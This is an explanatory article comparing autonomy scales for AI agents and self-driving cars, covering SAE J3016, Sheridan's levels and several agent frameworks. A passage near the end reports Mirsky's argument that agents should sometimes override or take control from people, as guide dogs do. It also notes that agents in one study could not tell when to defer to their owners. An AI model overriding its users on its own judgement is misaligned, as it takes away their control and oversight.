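# Degrees of autonomy and delegated initiative in AI agents, from vehicles to general-purpose systems

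## What autonomy is, and how it differs from capability

AI systems differ in how much they do without a person's involvement, which engineers call autonomy. A robotaxi drives through a city with nobody at the wheel, but it goes only where its passenger asks. A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing and running software. When a programmer asks it to fix a fault, it chooses which files to read, which changes to try and which tests to run, but its settings may require it to ask before each step. It is not obvious which of the two is more autonomous, because the robotaxi needs less from a person while it works, but the coding agent decides more of what the work involves.

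### Agents and principals

The word "agent" has no agreed definition in AI, and researchers have used it in conflicting ways since the 1970s, as Lassiter and Bent show in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). OpenAI's definition covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's requires that a language model direct its own process and tool use. A program that follows a fixed script and consults a language model at one step could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. An older textbook definition, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, is far broader. It covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, including a thermostat.

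Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, take a middle position, defining an agent as a software system that contains one or more AI models, operates in an environment and takes actions there. This definition covers the coding agent and, if one counts the sensors and motors, the robotaxi. A general-purpose agent uses tools to carry out many kinds of task, usually with a language model at its core. The loose meaning of "agent" causes problems for users. Lassiter and Bent cite a user study in which participants were unsure what an agent could do, and some misjudged when they had to take over from it.

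The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The term comes from law and economics, where a client is an attorney's principal and shareholders are the principals of company directors. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, think the law on principals and agents is useful for AI because it already covers the scope of an agent's authority and the terms on which it may pass work to a subagent. The principal need not be the user. When an employee starts a coding agent at work, the employee is the user and the employer is the principal. Feng and colleagues also allow an AI system to be a user. If a chatbot passes a medical question to a specialised medical agent, the chatbot becomes that agent's user, although both are working for the person who asked.

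### Autonomy as something people grant

*Autonomy* is the extent to which the people who build or run a system let it operate without human involvement. *Capability* is what the system can accomplish, regardless of what it is permitted to do. Some definitions don't separate the two. Roboticists commonly define autonomy as the ability to operate without a human operator for a protracted period, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel likewise describe it as a capacity to act without external direction or control.

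Feng and colleagues use one example to argue for separating autonomy from capability. An agent is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and its model, its tools and the computer it runs on stay the same at every setting. At one setting, the user plans the research while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. At another, the agent drafts its own plan, finds the data, writes the analysis and delivers a finished report, and the user can only watch or switch it off. Feng and colleagues describe five such settings, each with a different role for the user, from operator to observer. A weak agent that nobody supervises is also highly autonomous, though it will do its work badly. That case is awkward to describe if autonomy is defined as an ability.

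There is some evidence of the opposite mismatch. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its models could handle more autonomy than they exercised in practice, and called the difference a "deployment overhang". Part of the evidence came from the company's internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on internal users' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Taken alone, these figures support only the weaker claim that people gave the agent more autonomy as it improved. They also come from Anthropic's own staff, who are not typical users.

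Capability influences autonomy even if it does not determine it, as Feng and colleagues accept. The two are hard to separate in their proposed test of autonomy. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then with increasing help from a user until it reaches a chosen pass rate, and its level depends on how much help it needed. The test is at least partly a test of capability, because a better model would need less help under identical settings.

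Philosophers often use autonomy in a stronger sense to mean self-government, which involves having ends of one's own and being able to reflect on them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe one tradition, associated with Harry Frankfurt, that centers on this kind of reflection. A dog eats when it is hungry, but a person can ask why they eat under stress and make a rule against it. Autonomy in the engineering sense does not require self-government. A robotaxi can drive all day without help and without reflecting on why it does so.

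### Agency and initiative

People also often confuse autonomy with *agency*, which here means the range of actions available to a system. For a software agent, that range depends largely on its tools. Feng and colleagues imagine an agent that can use only a calculator but runs continuously in the background, working through large volumes of sums without supervision. It has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

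Agency is also distinct from capability. A poor model with the password to a bank account has much more agency than an excellent one with only a calculator. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, add that information matters as much as tools, because an agent can do little about what it cannot see. They also treat agency as relative to the task, so a new tool adds to an agent's agency only if it widens the range of outcomes the agent can bring about in that task.

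Safin and Balta argue that designers cannot set agency and autonomy separately in practice, although the two are separate in principle. The less a person is present to catch errors, the narrower the agent's reach should be. They describe two arrangements that would satisfy this rule in a public office. In one, the agent can update records and send formal notices, but an official triggers every step by hand. In the other, the agent scans new legislation day and night and posts briefings to an internal dashboard, but cannot alter official records. They consider the combination of high agency and high autonomy the hardest to deploy, as in an agent that completes a whole procurement alone and writes to authoritative records at every step.

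Safin and Balta draw the trade-off as a set of curves without a formula or measurements, so it is an argument about design rather than a finding. It is most persuasive for actions that are hard to undo. An error in a draft note does little harm because a caseworker can amend it, but reversing a submitted filing may take a formal appeal. They count how reversible an action is as part of agency, because a person's signature does not make the action any easier to reverse.

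*Delegated initiative* is the authority to choose subgoals, start actions or act unasked on someone's behalf. The robotaxi has little of it, because the passenger chooses the destination and the car chooses only its lane and when to turn. The coding agent has more, even when it must ask before each step, because it works out which steps to propose. An agent that watches an inbox and drafts replies unasked has still more, even if it cannot send anything without approval.

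### The ten-level scale

Engineers were grading automation long before language models existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and mechanical arms. Commercial divers were dying in the North Sea, and no robot of the time could do a one-off repair by itself, so it was practical to divide the work between an operator and a computer.

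A mechanical arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology from the same period is an example of such a division. The operator pressed buttons to record a routine for removing a nut. The arm would grip the nut, turn it halfway around, pull, and repeat if the force on the arm showed that the nut was still on its bolt. The computer then ran the routine without help and returned control once the nut was free. The operator could take over at any point by pulling the control stick or pressing a stop button.

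According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, he and Verplank proposed their levels of automation to counter the then common idea that a system is either automated or not. The familiar form of the scale has ten steps.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
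| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

If the operator has left the room, the action goes ahead at level 6 of the table but not at level 5.

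### Four stages instead of one number

Most machines take over some parts of a job more than others, which a single scale cannot show. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore rate automation separately for four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision.

A navigation app on a driver's phone is a good test case to compare with basic cruise control, which only holds a set speed.

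| Function | Navigation app | Basic cruise control |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | High: collects the car's position and traffic reports | Low: measures only the car's own speed |
| Analysing it | High: estimates the arrival time for each route | Low: compares the speed with the driver's setting |
| Deciding | Middle: recommends a route, which the driver may ignore | Low: the driver chooses the speed |
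| Acting | None: the driver steers, accelerates and brakes | High, for one task: works the throttle |

On the ten-level scale, the app's choice of route is at about level 4 and its control of the car is at level 1. Averaging its ratings would put it near cruise control, though the two devices have almost nothing in common, and would hide what the driver still has to do. Someone using the app must do all the driving but doesn't need to check traffic reports, while someone using cruise control must watch the road and judge when the speed has become unsafe. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human work as well as replacing it, and the four ratings give at least a rough indication of which parts of the work change.

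The same method works for the coding agent from the opening contrast. The agent reads files, diagnoses the fault and chooses a repair with little or no help, then waits for permission to act. Its automation is therefore high on the first three functions and at level 5 on the last, action. If the user turns on auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking permission for each step, only the rating for action rises.

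Researchers disagree about how far such models should guide design. In his book, Sheridan replies to critics of the 1978 scale that it was never meant as design guidance, but Parasuraman and colleagues did offer their model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate. Jamieson and Skraaning, responding to a critique by the researcher David Kaber, agree that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Sheridan has also become doubtful, suggesting in a commentary quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* that a science of dividing work between people and machines may be unachievable. He expects people to keep designing large systems mostly by experience and trial and error. These objections apply to using the ratings to predict how people will perform. The four functions still describe who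 does what better than one number does, but carmakers rely on a single-number scale of their own, the six SAE levels.

### In, on and out of the loop

A shorter vocabulary describes the person's position instead of the machine's. A person is *in the loop* when the system cannot go ahead until they act. They are *on the loop* when the system goes ahead by itself while they watch and can step in. They are *out of the loop* when it goes ahead and they cannot step in before the action takes effect.

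Levels 1 to 5 of the ten-level scale keep the person in the loop, and level 6 puts them on it. Higher levels are harder to place because the person's position depends on timing and on whether anyone can reverse the action. Someone who learns of a payment after the money has gone is out of the loop for that payment, though they may still be on the loop for the rest of the task. The person's position also varies between decisions within the same system. A robotaxi passenger is in the loop for choosing the destination but out of it for steering.

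People move between these positions as they get used to a system. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users tend to shift from checking each action to auto-approve, yet interrupt the agent more often than newcomers do. The shift takes them from in the loop to on the loop, but it does not have to mean they pay less attention. Feng and colleagues worry about users who still approve each request but do so as a formality. A person who clicks "yes" without reading is in the loop by definition but contributes almost nothing to the decision.

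## How the levels of driving automation are defined

Carmakers, regulators and journalists usually describe driving systems with a scale of six levels, from 0 for no driving automation to 5 for full driving automation. The scale comes from J3016, a document that SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, first issued in January 2014. SAE largely adopted an earlier German scale and added Level 5. The April 2021 edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is a joint revision with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO's edition (2021) is technically equivalent and has the same title. A successor has been in preparation since August 2023, according to DIN, the German standards institute.

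### The driving task

The levels describe how a person and a machine share the *dynamic driving task*, the moment-to-moment and tactical work of driving. The task includes steering, controlling speed, planning manoeuvres, and using lights, signals or the horn to make the vehicle noticeable to other people. The rest is noticing, classifying and responding to things such as a cyclist or a lane closure, which SAE calls *object and event detection and response*.

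The driving task includes tactical decisions, such as whether to overtake a lorry, but excludes strategic ones, such as whether to travel, when, where to and by which route. A robotaxi company can therefore automate its route planning and dispatch without changing the level of its cars. The SAE levels leave out most of what delegated initiative covers, since a Level 5 car could drive almost anywhere and still go only where its owner sent it.

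Every feature from Level 1 to Level 4 has an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which its makers designed it to work. These may include the type of road, the weather, the speed, the time of day or the location. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that drives only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A brief change in conditions does not always take the car out of its domain. A motorway feature that needs visible lane lines may get through a short faded stretch by using its map or following the car in front. If the lines stay faded for longer, it prompts the person to take over. Features at Levels 3 and 4, but not at Levels 1 and 2, have to prevent anyone from switching them on outside their domain.

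*Fallback* is the response required of a person or the system when the system fails or leaves its domain. It often ends in a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state for a vehicle that cannot safely continue its trip. A driverless car with a fault might switch on its hazard lights, park at the roadside and call for help. A person who performs the fallback can instead keep driving, for example by taking the wheel and steering around a crash scene that a traffic-jam feature cannot handle.

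As a last resort, some vehicles make a controlled stop in their own lane if nobody responds to a takeover request or a power failure disables the whole driving system. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and does not count it as fallback, so stopping in its lane when the user has fallen asleep does not qualify a Level 3 car for Level 4.

### Assigning a level

SAE's method is a sequence of questions about a single driving feature:

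1. Does it steer or control speed on a sustained basis? If it does neither, it is at Level 0.
2. Does it do both at the same time? If it does only one, it is at Level 1.
3. Does it also do all the watching and responding? If not, it is at Level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback whenever one is needed? If not, it is at Level 3.
5. Is its domain limited? If so, it is at Level 4, and if not, at Level 5.

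The levels count only "sustained" automation, so automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment, does not raise a car above Level 0. Basic cruise control also stays at Level 0, because it holds a set speed regardless of traffic. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front, is at Level 1.

The answers also determine the person's role while the feature is on. At Levels 0 to 2, the person is the driver and must supervise the feature. At Level 3, the person becomes a *fallback-ready user*, who may stop watching the road but must take over on request. At Levels 4 and 5, anyone in the car is a passenger. SAE reserves the term *automated driving system* for Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the whole driving task.

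Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro is a Level 2 system that steers and controls speed from door to door under the driver's supervision. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reported that its US launch would begin in December 2026 with early access in selected California cities.

Level 3 is harder to find on sale, but Chinese companies have been trying it on public roads. China Daily's *China grants first ever L3 autonomous driving approvals* reports that China's industry ministry approved a Changan electric sedan that can drive itself in a single lane in traffic jams, at up to 50 km/h, on specified expressways in Chongqing. Caixin Global's *Changan Auto Deploys Level 3 Self Driving Fleet on Public Roads* (2025) described a pilot service in the city with 46 cars from Deepal, a Changan unit. Only certified drivers could use them.

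Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, are the best-known Level 4 example. Božović (2026) classifies them as Level 4 in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*. Walford reported in December 2026 that robotaxi fleets were growing on three continents.

| | MB.Drive Assist Pro | Changan sedan | Waymo robotaxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering and speed | System | System | System |
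| Watching and responding | Driver, with some help from the system | System | System |
| Fallback | Driver | Fallback-ready user | System |
| Domain | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Level | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The Mercedes system can handle a far wider range of streets than the Changan sedan, which drives slowly in one lane of an expressway. The Mercedes system is still classified at a lower level of automation because its driver must watch the road the whole time, while the person in the Changan does not have to.

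The line between Levels 3 and 4 causes more confusion, since a car at either level may prompt someone to drive. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to J3016, separates them by the reason for the prompt. At Level 3, the person has to drive to keep the trip safe. At Level 4, the person may have to drive to reach the destination, but safety does not depend on it. For example, a Level 4 motorway feature might alert a sleeping passenger as the exit approaches. If the passenger does not wake up, the car brings itself to a safe stop.

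Waymo's cars fall short of Level 5 because their domain is limited. A Level 5 system would have to drive on any road, at any hour and in any weather that a typically skilled driver could reasonably manage. It could still pull over in a white-out snowstorm or a flood. SAE also allows a company to restrict a Level 5 car to one country for legal or business reasons, as long as the limit is not a technical one.

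### What a level describes

A level applies to a driving feature while someone is using it, though people often speak of "a Level 3 car". One vehicle might have Level 1 adaptive cruise control, a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 automated parking. With all of them off, it is at Level 0. The person's role changes with the feature in use, so someone might drive to the motorway, ride as a passenger while a Level 4 feature drives, and drive again after the exit. A level describes the whole vehicle only if the vehicle is built to drive itself on every trip.

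A level also describes intended roles, which may differ from what happens on the road. The manufacturer assigns an automated feature's level, and SAE says that no set of tests could conclusively identify or verify it. Someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 feature is still classed as its fallback-ready user, even though they are not ready to take over. A feature designed for Level 5 does not drop to Level 4 because it meets a road it cannot handle. A prototype robotaxi designed for Level 4 is already at Level 4 during road tests, even with a test driver supervising every manoeuvre.

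SAE's method is almost the reverse of the test that Feng and colleagues propose for software agents, which determines an agent's level by measuring how much help it needs. SAE separates autonomy from capability more fully. If Mercedes-Benz's system drove for a year without needing a correction, it would still be at Level 2 as long as the company required drivers to supervise it.

The separation is not complete, because a manufacturer that assigns Level 4 also claims that the feature can reach a minimal risk condition without human help whenever it needs to. *Driving Automation Definitions* describes a stated level and domain as the developer's promise to the public about what the feature can do. This reading seems right. People need to know before the trip starts whether they have to watch the road, and they can learn this from the promise, but it is only as reliable as the company making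 it.

J3016 is descriptive and sets no performance requirements. SAE warns against calling a feature "unsafe" or "non-compliant" for failing to meet a level's definition. Two Level 4 services could have very different crash rates, so comparing their safety requires looking at their safety records.

### Why SAE avoids "autonomous"

Section 7 of J3016 lists terms that SAE advises against, including "self-driving", "unmanned", "robotic" and "autonomous". Researchers in robotics and AI originally used "autonomous" for systems with both the ability and the authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. People later extended it to everything such a system does, so it came to mean little more than "automated". Some people now use it only for Level 5 and others for every level, while some American state laws apply it to roughly Level 3 and above.

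SAE also objects that the word "autonomous" hides a vehicle's dependence on outside sources. If a car needs them for important functions, such as collecting data, SAE would call it cooperative rather than autonomous. In law, autonomy means self-government, which no driving system has, because it runs on algorithms and obeys its users' commands.

The legal objection barely applies to the engineering sense of autonomy, which does not require self-government. The point about dependence is more serious, because a car with nobody inside may still get help from people elsewhere.

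### Remote assistance and remote driving

SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) notes that the 2021 revision added terms for this kind of help. *Remote assistance* is information or advice that a remote person gives a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The vehicle still does the driving. For example, a robotaxi might stop because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. An assistant can also draw a new path around roadworks for the car to follow.

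In *remote driving*, a person performs some or all of the driving task remotely in real time, for instance by steering or braking. SAE does not count this as driving automation. The remote driver can be close to the car. Someone who stands beside a car and holds down a button on the key while the car parks itself is a remote driver under the definition, because that person watches for obstacles and can stop the car by releasing the button.

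A vehicle's level can depend on whether it needs a person to make it safe or only to get it moving again. If a robotaxi sometimes relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, it is at Level 3, even when every seat is empty. If it reaches a safe stop by itself and someone then drives it back to the depot by remote control, it can still be at Level 4. An observer in the street could easily mistake one case for the other.

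### Are the levels a ladder?

SAE International's J3016 calls the levels nominal rather than ordinal, which means that the numbers are names and do not rank systems by merit, sophistication or order of deployment. The scale is still easy to read as a ladder of progress, with each level better than the one below and Level 5 as the goal. The headline of Božović's article, which asks what it would take for Waymo to reach Level 5, fits that reading.

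A system at a lower SAE level can be more technically advanced than one at a higher level. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, because barriers keep everything else out of their way. A Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is a far greater technical achievement.

Recent product decisions also suggest that carmakers don't deploy the levels in a fixed order. The consultancy TechInsights (2026) found that carmakers outside China were giving up on Level 3 and concentrating on advanced Level 2 systems and Level 4 robotaxis. Mercedes-Benz replaced its Level 3 Drive Pilot with a Level 2 system in the new S-Class. According to WardsAuto, the company is also developing a Level 3 system that works at higher speeds and testing a Level 4 robotaxi in Abu Dhabi.

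SAE's levels are, however, ordered in one respect, by how much of the driving task the system takes over. Each question in the sequence adds a function to those before it, and J3016's account of its origins mentions "a step-wise progression through the levels". The levels don't show how hard the task is, because that depends mostly on the domain. J3016 acknowledges that role and domain are separate dimensions, which it combines into one set of levels for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature has to give both its level and its domain, but in ordinary use people tend to leave out the domain.

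The trade press has tried to restore some of the missing detail with its own labels. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) calls MB.Drive Assist Pro a "Level 2++" system. SAE forbids fractional and qualified levels because they blur who is responsible for what, and in this case the objection seems right. The plus signs suggest that the driver of a Level 2++ car has less to do than other Level 2 drivers, but the duty to supervise is the same. The Mercedes system differs from a simple motorway assistant mainly in its wider domain, which could be described without changing the level number.

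### The trouble with Level 3

A different complaint about Level 3 is that it lets people stop paying attention to the road and then requires them to resume driving at short notice, perhaps in a difficult situation. When BMW dropped its Level 3 system from the 7 Series, TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) concluded that this handover problem had been "managed rather than solved".

SAE's defence depends on the difference between monitoring and being receptive. People notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having listened for it, and a fallback-ready user has to notice a takeover request in the same way. The system must make the request early enough for the person to respond properly, and must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. The car may also be able to stop in its lane as a last resort.

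A fallback-ready user must also react to an obvious fault in the vehicle, such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side, even if the system issues no request to intervene. SAE does not expect the user to notice missing glass in a side mirror, since this would not affect how the system drives.

This makes the role coherent, but it does not show that people can perform it. Several seconds may be enough for someone glancing at a message but far too short for someone absorbed in a film. Only experiments on takeovers can show how well people manage, because the definitions assign the role according to the feature's design. If users regularly failed to respond, J3016 would still classify the feature as Level 3 and treat each failure as a person performing the role badly.

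The companies mostly gave commercial reasons for the recent withdrawals, so the withdrawals don't prove that the critics were right. BMW's system worked only on motorways with separated carriageways, at up to 60 km/h, and added €6,000 to the price of the car. Heise's *Autonomous Driving* reports that BMW cited limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand. S&P Global (2026) adds that systems of this kind regularly switched themselves off, which disappointed buyers. These problems come mainly from the systems' narrow domain, and would have hurt sales even if every driver had taken over perfectly.

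Parts of the industry are still pursuing Level 3. Volkswagen began testing a Level 3 system in the Chinese city of Hefei in October 2026 and aims to deliver cars with it in 2027, according to *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026).

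## Scales of autonomy for general-purpose AI agents

Software agents have no equivalent of SAE's J3016. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel observed in 2025 that researchers had no standard way to classify how autonomous an agent is. Several groups have since published scales, but the same level number rarely means the same thing on any two of them. Lassiter and Bent sort some of these scales by whether they rate the user's role, the AI's role or the agent's performance of tasks. The labels are also easy to mix up, since "consultant" refers to the AI at Level 2 of a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues but to the user at Level 3 of Feng and colleagues' scale.

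### Rating the user's role

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by what the agent leaves for the user to do. Their example at every level is a user asking the same agent for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy. The agent shares a computer with the user and can operate the graphical interface, browse the web, run code and write documents.

At Level 1 the user is an *operator*, who breaks the request into smaller jobs and does most of them. The agent can suggest search terms and code, and when asked it can summarise a report or look up a concept. It acts only when the user calls on it or approves a suggestion.

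At Level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it directly before dividing up the work. In the example, the agent reads the reports while the user handles the hypotheses and data analysis, and both add their findings to a shared document. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent notifies the user, who decides to skip it. If the agent starts citing papers that do not exist, the user can take over its part of the work.

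The Level 3 user is a *consultant*, who advises the agent while it plans and carries out the research. They might tell it to hold off on quantitative analysis until they have seen its research questions. They can comment on its findings, pause it or ask it to redo a step, and it asks them which parts of the literature to explore further. They may not be able to edit its work or take control, so they request changes by message.

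At Level 4 the user is an *approver*. Before the work starts, they can list actions that need their approval, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent displays its plan without inviting comments, picks its own datasets, and contacts the user only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. For example, if it asks for a password to an analysis tool and the user declines, it changes the analysis. Before writing a report, it proposes a bullet-pointed document and waits for the user to approve or reject the proposal. A Level 3 agent might instead have asked what the user wanted from the report.

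At Level 5, the user is an *observer* who can read the activity log and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise influence the work. The agent deals with obstacles on its own. Feng and colleagues think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. The exceptions they consider are closed environments, such as simulations, and work so complex that a user's corrections would make it worse.

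The scale combines how much the agent needs from a person with how much the person can do. These usually change together in the example, but they don't have to. An agent could work for hours without asking a question and still let its user interrupt, edit its files or take over. It would need as little from its user as a Level 5 agent, while letting the user do as much as a Level 2 agent does.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the levels to 30 products, using public documents and demonstrations available at the end of 2025. It placed chat assistants at Levels 1 to 3 and browser agents, such as Perplexity's Comet, at Levels 4 and 5. Business platforms often had two ratings, one for building an agent and one for running it. On HubSpot's platform, for example, a user builds an agent at Levels 1 to 3, but the finished agent can run at Level 5, starting by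 itself when a database changes.

ChatGPT Agent ranged from Level 2 to Level 4. As with SAE's scale, a level describes a way of using a product and often not the whole product. This range can surprise users, and Staufer and colleagues warn that people may not anticipate which chat requests will lead to actions in the outside world.

### Rating the system's independence

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate the system instead of the user. They adapt SAE's levels into six grades, each defined by the tasks a system can perform and the role its principal plays.

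| Grade | What the system can do | What the principal does |
|---|---|---|
| A.0: none | Act only as the principal dictates | Directs everything |
| A.1: restricted | Conduct a single automated task | Directly oversees all other tasks |
| A.2: partial | Conduct a range of automated tasks | Stays engaged, ready to take control at any time |
| A.3: intermediate | Perform most tasks independently | Gives input on critical decisions |
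| A.4: high | Perform all tasks independently in certain circumstances | Oversees the system outside those circumstances |
| A.5: full | Perform all tasks | Nothing: there is no oversight or control |

The range of tasks grows down the middle column while supervision shrinks down the right-hand one, so the grades work only for systems in which the two change together. Feng and colleagues describe a calculator agent that does sums in the background all day without supervision. Its single task suggests A.1, but its lack of supervision suggests A.5. An office assistant that can do almost any clerical job but waits for a signature at every step is also hard to grade, because its range of tasks suggests a high grade and its supervision a low one.

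SAE can combine the two because driving is a short, closed list of functions. Once a car steers, controls its speed and watches the road, only the fallback is left. A general-purpose agent has no such list, so it is unclear what total "most tasks" refers to. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also rate generality separately, so the range of tasks counts twice in their full description of an agent.

The adaptation also drops SAE's strictest requirement, that a Level 4 car reach a minimal risk condition without human help. At A.4, the principal provides oversight when the system leaves its usual circumstances, so an agent that needed human help every time this happened could still qualify. A car with the same need would be at SAE Level 3, so "high" autonomy is easier for a software agent to reach than for a car.

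At the top grade, A.5, the principal loses control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore consider this grade undesirable unless the system is contained, reliably aligned and significantly limited in its capabilities.

Grades on this scale are hard to convert into Feng and colleagues' levels. Staufer and colleagues treat A.3 as equivalent to Level 2, the collaborator level, but the match looks doubtful, even though Feng is an author of both the index and the five-level scale. An A.3 system does most of the work and needs a person only for critical decisions, so the person's role is closer to that of a consultant or an approver than a collaborator who takes on a share of the tasks.

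### What an organisation allows

Companies that deploy agents have a practical reason to rate ability and permission separately, because a new model can suddenly change what an agent is able to do, but the company still decides what to allow. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, gives the example of a machine whose ability to run a warehouse by itself does not authorise it to work as independently in a care home.

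Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, describe a scheme of this kind at ExxonMobil. Reviewers first give an agent a capability rating. A C1 system is a tool that returns a result when called, and a C2 system can advise. A C3 system corresponds to a junior operator and completes a task that a person has defined. A C4 system corresponds to a senior operator and can plan a whole workflow from a goal. A C5 system could run an entire operation.

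The reviewers then choose an *Allowed Autonomy Level*, which is how much independence the company authorises.

| Level | Informal name | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Hands on | The person does the work and calls the agent for single tasks |
| A2 | Instructions on | The agent advises, and the person takes every action |
| A3 | Eyes on | The agent acts under supervision, with approval or with ways to undo or limit harm |
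| A4 | Mind on | The person sets goals and limits and handles exceptions, but does not approve steps |
| A5 | Mind off | The organisation sets policies, and the agent decides and acts within them |

An agent's capability rating limits its autonomy level, so a C4 agent can have any level up to A4. If the risk at a level is unacceptable, the reviewers move to a lower one. An application that is too risky even at A1 goes back for redesign.

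Zheng and colleagues describe two agents that the company runs one level below their ceilings. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It is rated C4 but works at A3, because an unsupervised repair could corrupt the systems that use the data. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It is rated C3 but works at A2, so it may only advise. Its conclusions often depend on engineering judgement, and engineers cannot reverse a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

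These cases show that a company can apply the two ratings separately, but not that the lower setting prevented any harm, because that would require a comparison with the higher one. The ceiling is a rule of good practice, and a careless company can still leave a weak agent unsupervised. The rule suits planning agents better than simple automation. For example, an email spam filter is roughly a C1 system, but it acts all day without anyone prompting it, which A1 would not allow.

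*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines another permission scale, with labels easily confused with ExxonMobil's. An agent may only observe at A0 and only analyse or propose at A1. At A2 it may take a consequential action once a person approves, which ExxonMobil's A2 forbids. At A3 it may act alone within set limits, and at A4 it may also pass some of its authority to other agents.

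### Knowing when to hand over

A permission scale can require an agent to return control in difficult cases, but the agent still has to recognise them. Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) makes recognising such cases part of a six-level scale for robots and software, also modelled on the vehicle levels.

| Level | Mirsky's example |
|---|---|
| L0: no autonomy | A factory arm that repeats its motions even if the part is missing |
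| L1: support | A grammar checker whose corrections need the writer's approval |
| L2: occasional autonomy | A robot vacuum that cleans alone but needs help with new obstacles |
| L3: limited autonomy | A surgical robot that stitches a wound but calls the surgeon if there is unexpected bleeding |
| L4: full autonomy under constraints | A warehouse robot in a fenced site, which supervisors can override |
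| L5: full autonomy | A farm-management system that plans and runs planting, irrigation and harvesting without oversight |

An L3 agent decides when to transfer control to a person. The vacuum sometimes needs a person too, but only because it gets stuck. The surgical robot has to detect when it can't handle a situation, and do so while the surgeon still has time to act.

Mirsky uses the scale to argue that agents should sometimes override people, as guide dogs do. A dog that refuses to step into traffic disobeys at L2, and one that pulls its handler around an obstacle disobeys at L3, because it briefly takes control of the route. An L3 agent might therefore take control as well as give it up.

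In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts and unrestricted command-line access. The paper, which Mirsky co-wrote, places the agents at L2 on the scale. They could send email, run commands and manage files, but could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owners.

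The same agents often asked for detailed instructions, even when their owners had told them to act alone. Faulty scheduling software may explain part of this, but after repairing it, Shapira and colleagues still did not see the agents work independently without explicit instructions. Frequent questions do not raise an agent to L3, because it must ask in the right cases. An agent can ask about trivial steps and still take a serious one without asking.

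### One agent or many

All these scales rate one agent at a time, but programmers now often run several. A ladder of AI-assisted coding by the software engineer Steve Yegge, popular among programmers, runs from using no AI to building a system that coordinates many agents. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, objects that a single ladder merges two questions. One is how far a person lets a single agent proceed on its own, which Osmani calls agency, though it is closer to autonomy as defined here. The other is *orchestration*, or how many agents are running and who coordinates them.

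Running ten coding agents that each stop before every edit involves more orchestration but less autonomy than running one that works all night towards a measurable target. Osmani also describes "fleet cosplay", in which dozens of agents run in parallel while a person still works out by hand which jobs depend on others.

Osmani's own six levels partly undo this separation. At Level 0 the agent only suggests, and at Level 1 it acts but asks before anything consequential. At Level 2 it takes on a bounded task, and at Level 3 it works until it meets a measurable goal. The last two levels concern the number of agents. Several work in parallel at Level 4, and a manager agent assigns and checks their work at Level 5. Someone could therefore move from Level 3 to Level 4 by starting more agents without giving any of them more independence, a case the two axes describe better than the levels do.

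### One coding agent on five scales

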